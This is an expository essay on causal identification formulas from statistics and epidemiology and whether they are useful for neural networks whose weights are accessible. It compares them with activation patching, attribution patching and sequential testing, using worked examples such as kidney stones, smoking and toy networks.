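# When observational causal identification formulas make sense for fully accessible neural networks

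## Causal effects, passive data and the formulas that connect them

A causal identification formula expresses the effect of a cause in terms of observational data, which are records of a system in which nobody set the cause. Epidemiologists and economists rely on such formulas when they cannot experiment. They cannot, for example, order a random half of a population to smoke. The best-known formulas are back-door adjustment, front-door adjustment and instrumental variables. Machine-learning researchers have applied all three to neural networks, even though anyone who has a network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) can set any quantity inside the network to any value, run it again and read off the result. To judge what an observational formula adds in that case, one needs to know what it computes and which assumptions it requires.

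### Seeing a treatment and setting it

A British study of kidney stones, *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), has become a standard example of a misleading raw comparison. It counted a treatment as successful if after three months the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Open surgery (treatment A) succeeded in 78% of patients and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation (treatment B), in 83%. But when the patients are split by stone size, treatment A has the higher success rate in each group.

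| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) | 78% (273 of 350) |
| Treatment B | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because large stones are harder to treat by either method, and 75% of the A group had them, compared with 23% of the B group. Bottou (2018) explains in *Confounding* that doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications except for patients with very large stones. Stone size is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

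Write x for the treatment, y for success and z for stone size. The conditional probability P(y | x) is the success rate among the patients who in fact received x. The interventional probability P(y | do(x)) is the rate that would follow if somebody gave x to every patient, whatever the size of the stone. Both are averages of the same rates for small and large stones, and lecture slides by Dechter (2022), in *CS 295*, set them side by side to show that only the weights differ:

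P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The first line weights each stone size by its share among the patients who got treatment x. The second uses its share among all patients. Of the 700 patients in the table, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, which gives:

- Treatment A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833
- Treatment B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

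So treatment A comes out about five percentage points ahead, whereas in the raw figures it is about five points behind. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same weights to the same data and also favours treatment A, open surgery.

These adjusted rates are correct only if there are no confounders besides stone size. Bottou notes that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of operation and its result. If it did, splitting the data by surgeon availability as well might change the ranking again, and we can't rule this out from the table.

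### Structural causal models and the three levels

A precise meaning for do(x) requires a model of how the data came about. A structural causal model, in the definition that Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) give in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, consists of background variables whose values come from outside the model, the variables that the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the kidney stones, with U for background variables, the functions are:

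- stone size: Z = f_Z(U_Z)
- treatment: X = f_X(Z, U_X)
- success: Y = f_Y(X, Z, U_Y)

The intervention do(X = A) replaces the second function with X = A and leaves the other two unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of Y that the altered model produces. Pearl (1995) defines causal effects this way in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* and credits Strotz and Wold (1960) with the idea of wiping out an equation.

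A causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable that its function uses. *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (Pearl, 2020) describes the graph as a qualitative abstraction of the model. It shows each function's inputs but not the function's form. Most of an investigator's assumptions are in the missing arrows, each of which means that one variable has no direct influence on another. The reference article *Causal Diagrams* (2017) calls a path that follows the arrows from tail to head a directed path, and the variables it reaches descendants of the starting variable. The graphs here are acyclic, so no variable is its own descendant.

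Researchers sort questions about such a model into three levels, known as Pearl's causal hierarchy:

- Association concerns what seeing one variable implies about another: how often do patients who had keyhole surgery recover?
- Intervention concerns what happens when somebody sets a variable: how many patients would recover if every one of them had keyhole surgery?
- A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a case that went differently: would this patient, whose keyhole surgery failed, have recovered after open surgery?

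Data from one level are not, in general, enough to answer questions at the next. Xia and colleagues prove a strong version of this for neural networks that serve as models of some outside system. For almost every structural causal model (the exceptions have measure zero), some network-based model reproduces all the observational probabilities but still gets interventions or counterfactuals wrong. More capacity does not help, because the data lack the necessary information.

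Dechter's slides give a small example of a causal effect that passive data cannot determine. A hidden variable U sets X, and in the records X always equals U. Two models agree about Y when X equals U, but when X and U differ, Y is always 0 under the first model and always 1 under the second. Passive records never include a mismatch between X and U, so both models generate identical data. Setting X to x from outside does create mismatches, and the models' probabilities that Y = 1 then differ by 1 − P(x), which is one half if X is a fair coin.

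### Identification and positivity

Identification means showing that this cannot happen for the effect in question. In Pearl's definition, an effect is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the observed variables together allow only one value for P(y | do(x)). This definition assumes unlimited data. Estimating the effect accurately from a finite sample is a separate, later step.

The definition also requires a positive distribution, meaning that every combination of values has some chance of occurring. For adjustment, every value of the cause must occur in every group under comparison, a condition called positivity. If surgeons had never used the keyhole operation on large stones, the table would have an empty cell, and the formula for treatment B would include a success rate that could not be calculated from the data.

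The estimate also becomes unreliable when very few patients in a group received the treatment. Dechter describes a second way of doing the same calculation, inverse probability weighting, in which each patient counts 1/P(x | z) times. An open-surgery patient with a small stone counts as about four patients (357/87), and one with a large stone as 1.3 (343/263). If only two patients with small stones had undergone open surgery, each would count as nearly 180, and the estimate would depend heavily on how those two fared. If none had, the weight would be undefined.

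### Back-door adjustment

The second of the two weighted averages above is the back-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Adjusting for background variables was common practice long before Pearl's paper. The open problem was to decide which variables to adjust for, and Pearl's back-door criterion answers it from the graph. Its name comes from paths that enter X through an arrow pointing at it, as if by the back door. Such a path can make X and Y vary together even if X has no effect on Y. The formula holds under these conditions:

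- No variable in Z is a descendant of X.
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X.
- Positivity holds: each value of x under study occurs at every value of z.

Adjusting for a variable blocks a path that passes through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head at that variable, which is then called a collider. A path with a collider is already blocked, and adjusting for the collider or one of its descendants opens it, so adjusting for more variables is not always safer. Adjusting for descendants of X is ruled out for a different reason, which is that it can remove part of the effect being measured. For example, comparing the two operations among patients with equal amounts of stone left afterwards would adjust away most of the benefit that the study set out to measure.

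Statisticians who work without graphs call the same requirement unconfoundedness. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, defines it to mean that, among units with equal background variables, the treatment received is independent of the outcomes the unit would have under each treatment. In the hospital example, surgeons may choose a treatment based on stone size, but among patients with stones of the same size, their choice must be unrelated to whether the patient would recover under each treatment.

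### Front-door adjustment

Sometimes the confounder is something that nobody has measured. Pearl's illustration is the old dispute over smoking and lung cancer, in which some people held that an unobserved genotype caused both the cancer and a craving for nicotine. Back-door adjustment is then impossible. The front-door formula instead uses a mediator M, a variable through which the cause acts on its effect, and in this example M is the tar deposited in the lungs:

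P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

The formula combines two simpler results. Nothing confounds smoking and tar, so P(m | do(x)) equals P(m | x). Tar and cancer share a back-door path, which runs from tar back to smoking, on to the genotype and then to cancer. Adjusting for smoking blocks this path because smoking lies on it, and the inner sum makes that adjustment. The index x′ runs over all the smoking habits in the population, while x is the particular habit that the intervention sets.

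Dechter's slides include invented figures that show the formula at work. Among 400 smokers, 380 have tar in their lungs; among 400 non-smokers, 20 do. Cancer strikes 15% of smokers with tar and 10% of those without, against 95% and 90% of non-smokers. In the raw data smoking looks like a powerful protection, with cancer in about 15% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers. The inner sum gives a cancer rate of 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.55 if everyone had tar and 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.50 if nobody did. Weighting these by how often each habit leads to tar gives:

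- everyone smokes: 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.5475
- nobody smokes: 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.5025

Smoking raises the risk of cancer by 4.5 percentage points, on these figures and on these assumptions:

- M intercepts every directed path from X to Y, so that smoking harms the lungs only through tar.
- No unblocked back-door path connects X and M.
- X blocks every back-door path between M and Y.
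- Positivity holds for the pairs (x′, m) in the formula: there must be smokers without tar and non-smokers with it.

The first assumption is demanding, and Pearl says plainly that readers must accept it for the calculation to hold. The last assumption is easy to overlook. If smoking always produced tar and nothing else did, the records would contain no smokers with clean lungs, and the inner sum would lack cases it needs to average.

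### Instrumental variables

Economists faced the problem of hidden confounding decades earlier because the people they study choose their own treatments. Imbens traces instrumental variables to the econometrics of the 1920s and illustrates the difficulty with Roy's 1951 model, in which each person hunts or fishes depending on which would bring them the larger catch. Comparing hunters with fishermen is therefore a poor way to estimate what an average person would catch in either job. Adjusting for schooling or family background does not fix this, because the choice depends on the outcomes being compared.

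An instrument is a variable that shifts the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. Z now denotes this instrument, as is usual in econometrics, and no longer a confounder. Suppose that Y = bX + U, where U collects everything else that affects Y and may be correlated with X. If Z is uncorrelated with U, then Cov(Z, Y) = b Cov(Z, X), and so

b = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, X)

Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1993; journal version 1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, applied the method to the effect of Vietnam-era military service on mortality. Men who served differed from men who did not in ways that no one had fully recorded, but a lottery set their draft priority. With a two-valued instrument, the ratio is the difference in average outcome between the two lottery groups divided by the difference in the share who served. If a high-priority number raised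 service from 20% to 40% and deaths from 2.0% to 2.2% (made-up figures), the estimated effect of serving would be 0.2 percentage points divided by 0.20, or a one-percentage-point increase in mortality.

The ratio depends on the following:

- Relevance: Z is associated with X, since otherwise the denominator is zero.
- Independence: Z shares no causes with Y. A fair lottery secures this.
- Exclusion: Z affects Y only through X. This would fail if men with unlucky numbers stayed in college to escape the draft and the extra schooling changed their health.
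- A restriction on how effects vary, such as the linear equation above with the same b for everyone.

The fourth entry sets this method apart from the other two. Pearl shows that, without an assumption about the form of the functions, a graph with an instrument and a hidden confounder does not identify P(y | do(x)), and the data yield only upper and lower bounds on it. Angrist and colleagues replace linearity with monotonicity, the assumption that no one does the opposite of what the instrument encourages. The ratio then equals the average effect among compliers, here the men who would serve if their number came up but not otherwise. It does not measure the effect on volunteers, who would have served anyway.

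### The experiments that the formulas replace

Each of these formulas replaces an experiment that nobody could run. Pearl opens the 1995 paper with soil fumigants and oat yields, where a randomised trial is infeasible because farmers insist on choosing which plots to treat. In the smoking example, the experiment would be unethical. The draft lottery randomised who was called up but not who served. In the kidney-stone study, an experiment would have meant overruling doctors' judgement about their own patients.

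Where an experiment is possible, it needs far fewer assumptions than a formula. If a coin decides who gets which operation, the function for X no longer takes stone size as an input, so the arrow from Z to X disappears. Randomization also removes the arrows into X from every other confounder, including those nobody has thought of, so P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). A formula gives the same quantity only under assumptions about the graph. Observational studies usually cannot test these assumptions, which Pearl calls the basic limitation of the approach, although data can contradict some consequences of the assumptions behind an instrument.

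### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one vector for each token position through a stack of layers, often several dozen. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes along the way, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next.

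A standard layer has two components: attention and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then takes a weighted sum of the information from them. Models that do not generate text from left to right may also attend to later positions. The MLP processes each position separately.

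Neither component overwrites the vector that it receives. It adds its output to it. For a vector h, leaving out some rescaling, a typical layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where Attention(h) also draws on the vectors at other positions. The running sum at each position is the residual stream, and the bare h in the first equation is a skip connection, a route by which the vector passes the component unchanged. Because of these routes, what an early layer writes can reach the output directly, or by way of any combination of later components and positions. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. The architecture and the weights together spell out every function in this chain, so a network is itself a structural causal model whose equations are all known.

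## Stating the question and measuring an activation's effect directly

Anyone with a network's weights can answer some, but not all, causal questions about it by experiment. Suppose a language model refuses a request and someone asks why. The proposed cause might be an activation, something about the prompt, a choice the developers made in training, or a circumstance in which people use the model. An investigator first has to specify which of these the question is about, then determine whether an experiment can answer it.

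### Four tests of the supposed cause

An experiment will do if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Can the investigator set the supposed cause?
- Does setting it mean what the question means?
- Can the investigator do this on the inputs that matter?
- Is it affordable?

The four versions of the refusal question fare differently, and only the activation passes all four tests as a rule.

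| Supposed cause of refusals | Can one set it? | Right meaning? | Relevant inputs? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation: a vector in the residual stream | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Concept in the prompt: harmful intent | Only by rewriting the prompt | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Training choice: examples of refusals in the training data | Yes, by retraining | Yes | Yes | Rarely, for a large model |
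| Condition in deployment: the app through which people reach the model | Not from outside the company | Yes, in principle | Not for past conversations | Depends on the company |

For an activation, the question might be whether a particular vector in one layer makes a refusal more likely. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an experiment using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The experimenters average the directions of several refusal-related features into one vector d. While the model writes its reply, they replace the residual-stream vector x with x + βd, where β sets the size of the change. As controls, they use random directions and random groups of the same number of features to see whether any disturbance would have a similar effect.

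The effect of harmful intent is harder to measure because no single variable in the network's computation corresponds to it. An experimenter can change "poison" to "season" in a request and run the model again, but the edit also changes the topic and the likely next words, so the result combines the effects of all these changes. Retraining without the examples of refusals would measure exactly the effect of including them, but for a large model it could cost as much as the original training. People choose which app they use, and users of different apps may ask for different things. An outside auditor with a file of past conversations is in much the same position as the doctors comparing kidney-stone operations.

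Even overwriting an activation directly can measure something other than what a researcher wants to know. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) overwrote the output of attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters and found that later layers partly compensated. When the overwritten layer was in the middle of the network, later layers offset about 70% of the drop in the score of the model's preferred next token. The experiment correctly measures what happens when a layer loses its normal output, but the small effect would mislead somebody who wanted to know how much the layer contributes in the intact network.

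### A network as a fully known causal model

When McGrath and colleagues treat a network as a structural causal model, the input serves as the background variable. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a small example:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is an input drawn from some collection, H₁ and H₂ are activations, and Y is the output. The intervention do(H₁ = h) replaces the first equation with a constant, so the output becomes f₃(f₂(h)). Once the input and the intervention are fixed, no randomness remains.

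Replacing the equation also removes confounding. Suppose a toy network has H = X and Y = 2H + X, where the input X is 0 or 1 and the X term in Y comes from a skip connection. In ordinary runs, Y is 0 when H is 0 and 3 when H is 1, a difference of 3. But if the experimenter keeps X at 0 and sets H to 1, Y is 2. The effect of H is therefore 2, and the other 1 comes from the input, which influences both H and Y. The experimenter doesn't need to know about the skip connection to measure this effect correctly.

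Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. McGrath and colleagues treat this randomness as another background variable. An experimenter can avoid it by reading the probabilities directly, or hold it fixed by using the same random numbers with and without the intervention. If the outcome is whether a whole reply is a refusal, the experimenter can also generate several replies per prompt and average the results.

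Running the same input twice, changing an activation in only one run, shows how that particular output would have differed with the other activation value. This counterfactual is more informative than an average effect, and a hospital can't observe the equivalent for a patient.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Abstraction* that in an obvious sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. They point out that researchers can measure and set a network's smallest parts with perfect precision, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies. Researchers still lack an account that a person can understand. The network's equations determine what would happen if one changed a given number among billions, but somebody still has to choose the number and do the calculation.

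### The procedure, step by step

The usual way of doing this calculation is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". To find out where the model holds the information that separates the two, an experimenter proceeds as follows:

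1. Choose the inputs. The Eiffel Tower prompt is the source and the Colosseum prompt the target. A serious study needs many such pairs.
2. Choose the component, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, or the output of one MLP.
3. Choose the replacement value, in this case the component's value on the source prompt. (Zero or an average over many prompts would answer a different question.)
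4. Choose the output measure. A common one is the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", a logit being the raw score that a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities.
5. Run the source prompt and save the activation. Run the target prompt unchanged, then run it again with the saved activation in place of its own.
6. Repeat for the other pairs, average the change in output and report the uncertainty.

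For a prompt x, an activation A with replacement value a′, and an output measure g, the quantity that comes out is

effect = average over prompts of [ g(x | do(A = a′)) − g(x) ]

The choice of prompts determines what this number measures. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the Colosseum as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that represent the prompt's language. Patching between prompts that differ only in whether they ask for the city or the country locates those that select which fact to recall.

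Researchers often convert the change into a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs. In an invented example, the logit difference is 4 on the source prompt, −3 on the target prompt and 2.25 after patching, so the patch recovers (2.25 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 75% of the source behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the share can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it means little when the gap is close to zero. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control and repeating the test on prompts that were not used to find the component.

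Software mistakes are a more mundane risk. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to do something can backfire, checks for them by requiring that a run with nothing patched reproduce the original probability exactly. The study patched 250 prompts, half from failures and half from successes where possible. This split is sensible for comparing the two groups, but a plain average over all 250 would describe the artificial mixture rather than the prompts users send.

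### The error that remains

If the question is only about the prompts on the experimenter's list, running them all gives the exact answer. Usually, though, researchers want to draw conclusions about a larger population of prompts, and the error comes from sampling only some of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore treats interpretability as a problem of estimating quantities from finite data.

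This kind of error is easy to bound. If each score lies between 0 and 1 and the prompts are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality says that n runs are enough for a margin of ±ε with confidence 1 − δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The bound gives 738 patched runs for a margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, and about 18,400 for a margin of 0.01. It holds regardless of the network's internal structure. In the hospital data, by contrast, adding patients would narrow the margin of error but not remove any bias from the unrecorded availability of surgeons.

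No such bound covers prompts outside the population. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the prompt distribution on which they were measured. A vector that controls refusals on a test set of blunt requests for weapons may have little influence on the ambiguous medical questions that users ask. Anyone with the weights and a sample of those questions can check this by running the experiment on them too.

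### What exhaustive patching costs

The main practical objection to measuring effects directly is the amount of computation it takes. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for such studies, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in total. Heads are units that work in parallel inside an attention component. Patching each head separately on 100 prompts takes 14,400 patched runs. Testing all 10,296 pairs of heads on the same prompts takes just over a million. There are 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets of heads, or about 2 × 10⁴³, which is too many to test.

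Subsets matter because heads can be redundant. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, disabling only one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests heads one at a time may conclude that neither contributes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) proves that the effect measured by patching one component includes its interactions with others. It shows the problem in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some components look unimportant and others look too important, because their effect depends on the state of the other components.

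Larger models have too many components to patch exactly, even one at a time. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and exact patching needs a separate run for each. Compute also limits smaller experiments. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports 1,000 interventions in some settings but only 100 per condition on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, because interventions on it took more compute. With a tenth of the runs, the standard error of an average is about three times as large.

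### Estimating many effects from one gradient

Attribution patching is the standard shortcut. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation gives the rate at which the output changes when the activation moves slightly. Multiplying it by the full distance to the replacement value gives an estimate of the patch's effect:

estimated effect = gradient · (a′ − a)

One backward pass, as in training, computes the gradient for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components on a pair of prompts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the compute needed for exact patching grows with the number of prompts times the number of components, while for attribution patching it grows only with the number of prompts.

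The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output follows the S-shaped logistic curve and the patch moves the activation from −6 to 6. The curve is almost flat at −6, so the estimated change is 0.03, while the true change is 0.995. Kramár and colleagues find that attention produces this kind of error when a head already gives nearly all its weight to one position. They correct for it by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Another error arises when an activation has two large effects that nearly cancel, because a small error in estimating either one can make the total look negligible. To catch these cases, they repeat the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time.

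An investigator can still use exact patching to check the gradient estimates, by ranking all components by estimated effect and patching those at the top. This exposes any that have a large estimate but little real effect. Components with a large effect but a low estimate are harder to catch, so Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-ranked components to obtain a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them.

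How large are the errors in practice? Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Their correction adds a term for the curvature of the output along the path of the patch, either once or in several smaller steps. Some of their results, as percentages of the same range:

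| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works very well on some tasks but hardly at all on factual recall, and a single step can increase the error when the patch is large. These errors are large enough to change conclusions. One head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raised it only to 12th.

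A remedy that takes less compute is to measure some of the errors and use them to adjust the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch 256 neurons per layer exactly. They choose some of these neurons as a representative sample and add the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. On the indirect-object task, the correction brought the error below 1% in 2.1 seconds per layer, compared with 16.4 seconds for checking alone. On a grammar task, however, checking 32 neurons was enough and took less than half a second.

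Another approach, learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts, cut the error in average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%, but raised the error by 52% for one model on the indirect-object task. Exact patching revealed this failure by providing the correct answers for comparison.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is good enough

Researchers can also save runs by stopping once the result is clear. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a number of runs fixed in advance. Researchers who check after every batch and stop when the results look favourable will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

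Asiaee deals with this by using confidence sequences, intervals that an experimenter updates after every run and that have a 95% chance of containing the true value at all times at once. The experimenter must first state the estimand: the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions. One way to build the sequence is to widen Hoeffding's interval enough to allow for constant checking. A more efficient way treats each candidate value m for the true average as a bet. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and after each run multiplies it by

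1 + λ(score − m)

where λ is a stake chosen from the earlier results. If m is the true average the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Once it does reach 20, the experimenter can rule m out.

Betting needs far fewer runs when the scores vary little. Asiaee tested a group of 13 heads in GPT-2 small that recovered on average 97.2% of the model's behaviour on the indirect-object task. Certifying a recovery of at least 90% took 1,875 runs with the widened Hoeffding interval and 102 with betting. At the betting method's maximum stake of one half, a typical run multiplies the capital against m = 0.90 by 1 + 0.5 × 0.072 = 1.036, so the capital takes about 85 runs to reach 20. The stake starts at zero and has to build up, which adds some more runs.

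Testing all 144 heads rather than one group requires a stricter standard, because some heads will look important by luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% by 144, so the capital must reach 2,880 instead of 20. Because the capital grows by multiplication, this takes fewer than three times as many runs per head.

Choosing the interventions adaptively was less useful. Asiaee let the sampler concentrate on interventions that had already exposed failures and reweighted the results to keep the estimand the same. In a network that reads handwritten digits, showing that a poor simplified version fell below 70% agreement with the original took a median of 118 runs with adaptive sampling and 88 with random sampling. Certifying a good version at 90% took 3,800 runs with adaptive sampling and 1,217 with random sampling. The exact ratios are uncertain because each method was repeated only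 five times, but there is no sign that adaptive sampling reduced the number of runs.

A certificate also does not cover interventions outside the declared distribution. For example, one simplified network agreed with the original in 98% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 56% when the chance was 50%.

### Whether passive recordings are a cheaper substitute

Recording activations during ordinary runs and estimating their effects with an observational formula would reduce compute by at most a factor of about four compared with attribution patching, for the same number of prompts. Recording every activation takes one forward pass per prompt. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, which is about as much compute as four forward passes because a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. Neither amount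 grows with the number of components. The observational approach may well need more prompts, because activations that rise and fall together are hard to tell apart statistically.

An investigator who makes that saving loses the information in the weights about how the output depends on each activation. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares the two approaches to ranking neurons. One suppresses each neuron and measures the change in the probability of the right answer. The other sorts each neuron's recorded values into eight bins and calculates how much information the bin gives about the type of prompt. The second approach never uses the model's output, so a neuron can score highly by tracking the type of prompt even if nothing later in the network depends on that neuron.

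*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) points to the same danger in a different setting. It trains fast neural networks to imitate a slow simulator in which a policy-maker can impose a lockdown. A network trained only on runs without interventions could mispredict the lockdown's effect. Training on runs with interventions made those predictions more accurate, and the network was only slightly less accurate on ordinary runs.

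Passive data can help in choosing what to test. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) selects features that accompany successful reasoning in recorded runs, describes this step as observational, and then changes the features in the running model to see whether the answers improve. This use of the recordings needs no causal assumptions, since a bad candidate wastes only a few runs. Applying a causal formula to the recordings would save more work only if it replaced the test, and when the model can be run, the test takes too little work to justify skipping it. The case is different if somebody kept the activations but can no longer run the model, because then no experiment is possible.

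## What the observational formulas return inside a network

Replacing experiments with recordings makes sense only if the formulas return the right number. In a network small enough to check by hand, they sometimes do. The network has two inputs, X with variance 1 and W with variance 0.25. Both average zero, and they vary independently of each other from prompt to prompt. The network computes two activations and an output:

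H1 = X, H2 = X + W, Y = 2·H1 + H2

If an experimenter directly raises H2 by one, X, W and H1 stay the same, so Y goes up by exactly 1.

An analyst who has only recordings of ordinary runs might start by fitting a regression line to Y against H2. Its slope is Cov(H2, Y) / Var(H2). Since Y = 3X + W, the covariance is 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 and the variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the slope is 2.6. The line is too steep because X raises H2 and also raises Y through H1.

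Adjusting for H1 corrects this. Runs with the same H1 have the same X, so H2 differs between them only because W differs. Each extra unit of W adds one unit to H2 and one to Y. W is also a valid instrument for H2, because it is independent of X and affects Y only through H2.

Now take W out of the network, so that H2 = X and Y = 3X.

| Method | With W | Without W |
|---|---|---|
| Set H2 and rerun | 1 | 1 |
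| Regress Y on H2 | 3.25/1.25 = 2.6 | 3/1 = 3 |
| Adjust for H1 | 0.25/0.25 = 1 | 0/0 |
| Use W as an instrument | 0.25/0.25 = 1 | 0/0 |

Adjustment fails because runs with the same H1 now also have the same H2, so there are no differences in H2 to compare. The instrument fails because it no longer varies. Setting H2 still gives an effect of 1 because the output still adds H2 once.

### Why more recordings do not help

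Without W, the recordings fit many different networks. The equations Y = 2·H1 + H2, Y = 3·H2 and Y = 5·H1 − 2·H2 all give Y = 3X on every prompt, but the effect of H2 is 1 in the first, 3 in the second and −2 in the third. More prompts would fit all three equally well, so the effect is not identifiable from recordings of these variables alone. Some regression routines can hide this problem because, given two identical columns of data, they choose the smallest coefficients that fit. Here they would report an effect of 1.5 for each activation.

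Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes a toy brain with two areas that are either active together or silent together. Recordings of their overall activity can't show whether one area drives the other or they drive each other.

A closer example comes from medicine. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (Pitts, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether anaesthesia during pregnancy affects the child's later behaviour. An earlier study had found a 31% higher risk of a behavioural disorder among children whose mothers had their appendix or gallbladder removed while pregnant. But every mother who had the anaesthetic also had the operation, so records of nearly 16.8 million deliveries contain no case of one without the other. The usual remedies for poor overlap, such as dropping patients who have no counterpart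 in the other group, would exclude everybody here.

Pitts and colleagues get further by also assuming that a list of complications and birth outcomes carries the whole effect of surgery, and that anaesthesia does not affect anything on the list. They can then estimate the effect of anaesthesia alone from mothers who had the operation but none of its complications. This works only if complications vary among mothers who had the operation. In a network without randomness, the counterpart of a complication would be a later activation that H1 determines exactly, so it could not vary for a given value of H1.

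Near-copies cause almost as much trouble as exact copies. Suppose Y also depends on an unrecorded third input that has variance 1 and is independent of the other two. With n prompts, the standard error of the adjusted estimate is about 1/√(n·Var(W)). With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.02 when W has variance 0.25, but it is 1, as large as the effect, when W has variance 0.0001.

The experiment also faces a serious objection. Without W, H1 and H2 are always equal unless someone intervenes, so setting H2 alone creates a state that no input could cause. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) avoids such states by changing the input until the chosen neurons are less active and letting the change run through the unaltered network. In the toy network this would give 3, the same as the regression, because H1 changes along with H2. This is the correct value for how much Y changes when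 the input changes by enough to raise H2 by one, but it is not the effect of raising H2 alone.

### Back-door adjustment for the whole input or part of it

The whole input meets the first two back-door conditions for any activation. It is not a descendant of any other variable in the network, and it blocks every back-door path from the activation to the output because it determines all the earlier activations on those paths.

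The third condition fails for the same reason. The input determines every activation, so each prompt is its own group, like a stone size, and every member of the group gets the same "treatment". To predict the output under do(H2 = h), the formula needs P(y | h, z) for every prompt z, but recordings supply it only for prompts that produce h.

In *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) distinguish gaps that arise by chance from gaps that arise because a combination is impossible. The gap inside a network is of the second kind. In the paper's survey data, only 2% of the 57 students who had experienced violence in childhood and whose parents had particular levels of education were highly religious, just under the threshold for a reliable comparison. Nothing about their parents' education prevents students from being religious, so Chatton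 and colleagues treat this gap as chance and choose an estimator that extrapolates across it. But they write that if a combination is impossible, no statistical procedure can fix the problem, and the investigator has to change the population or the question.

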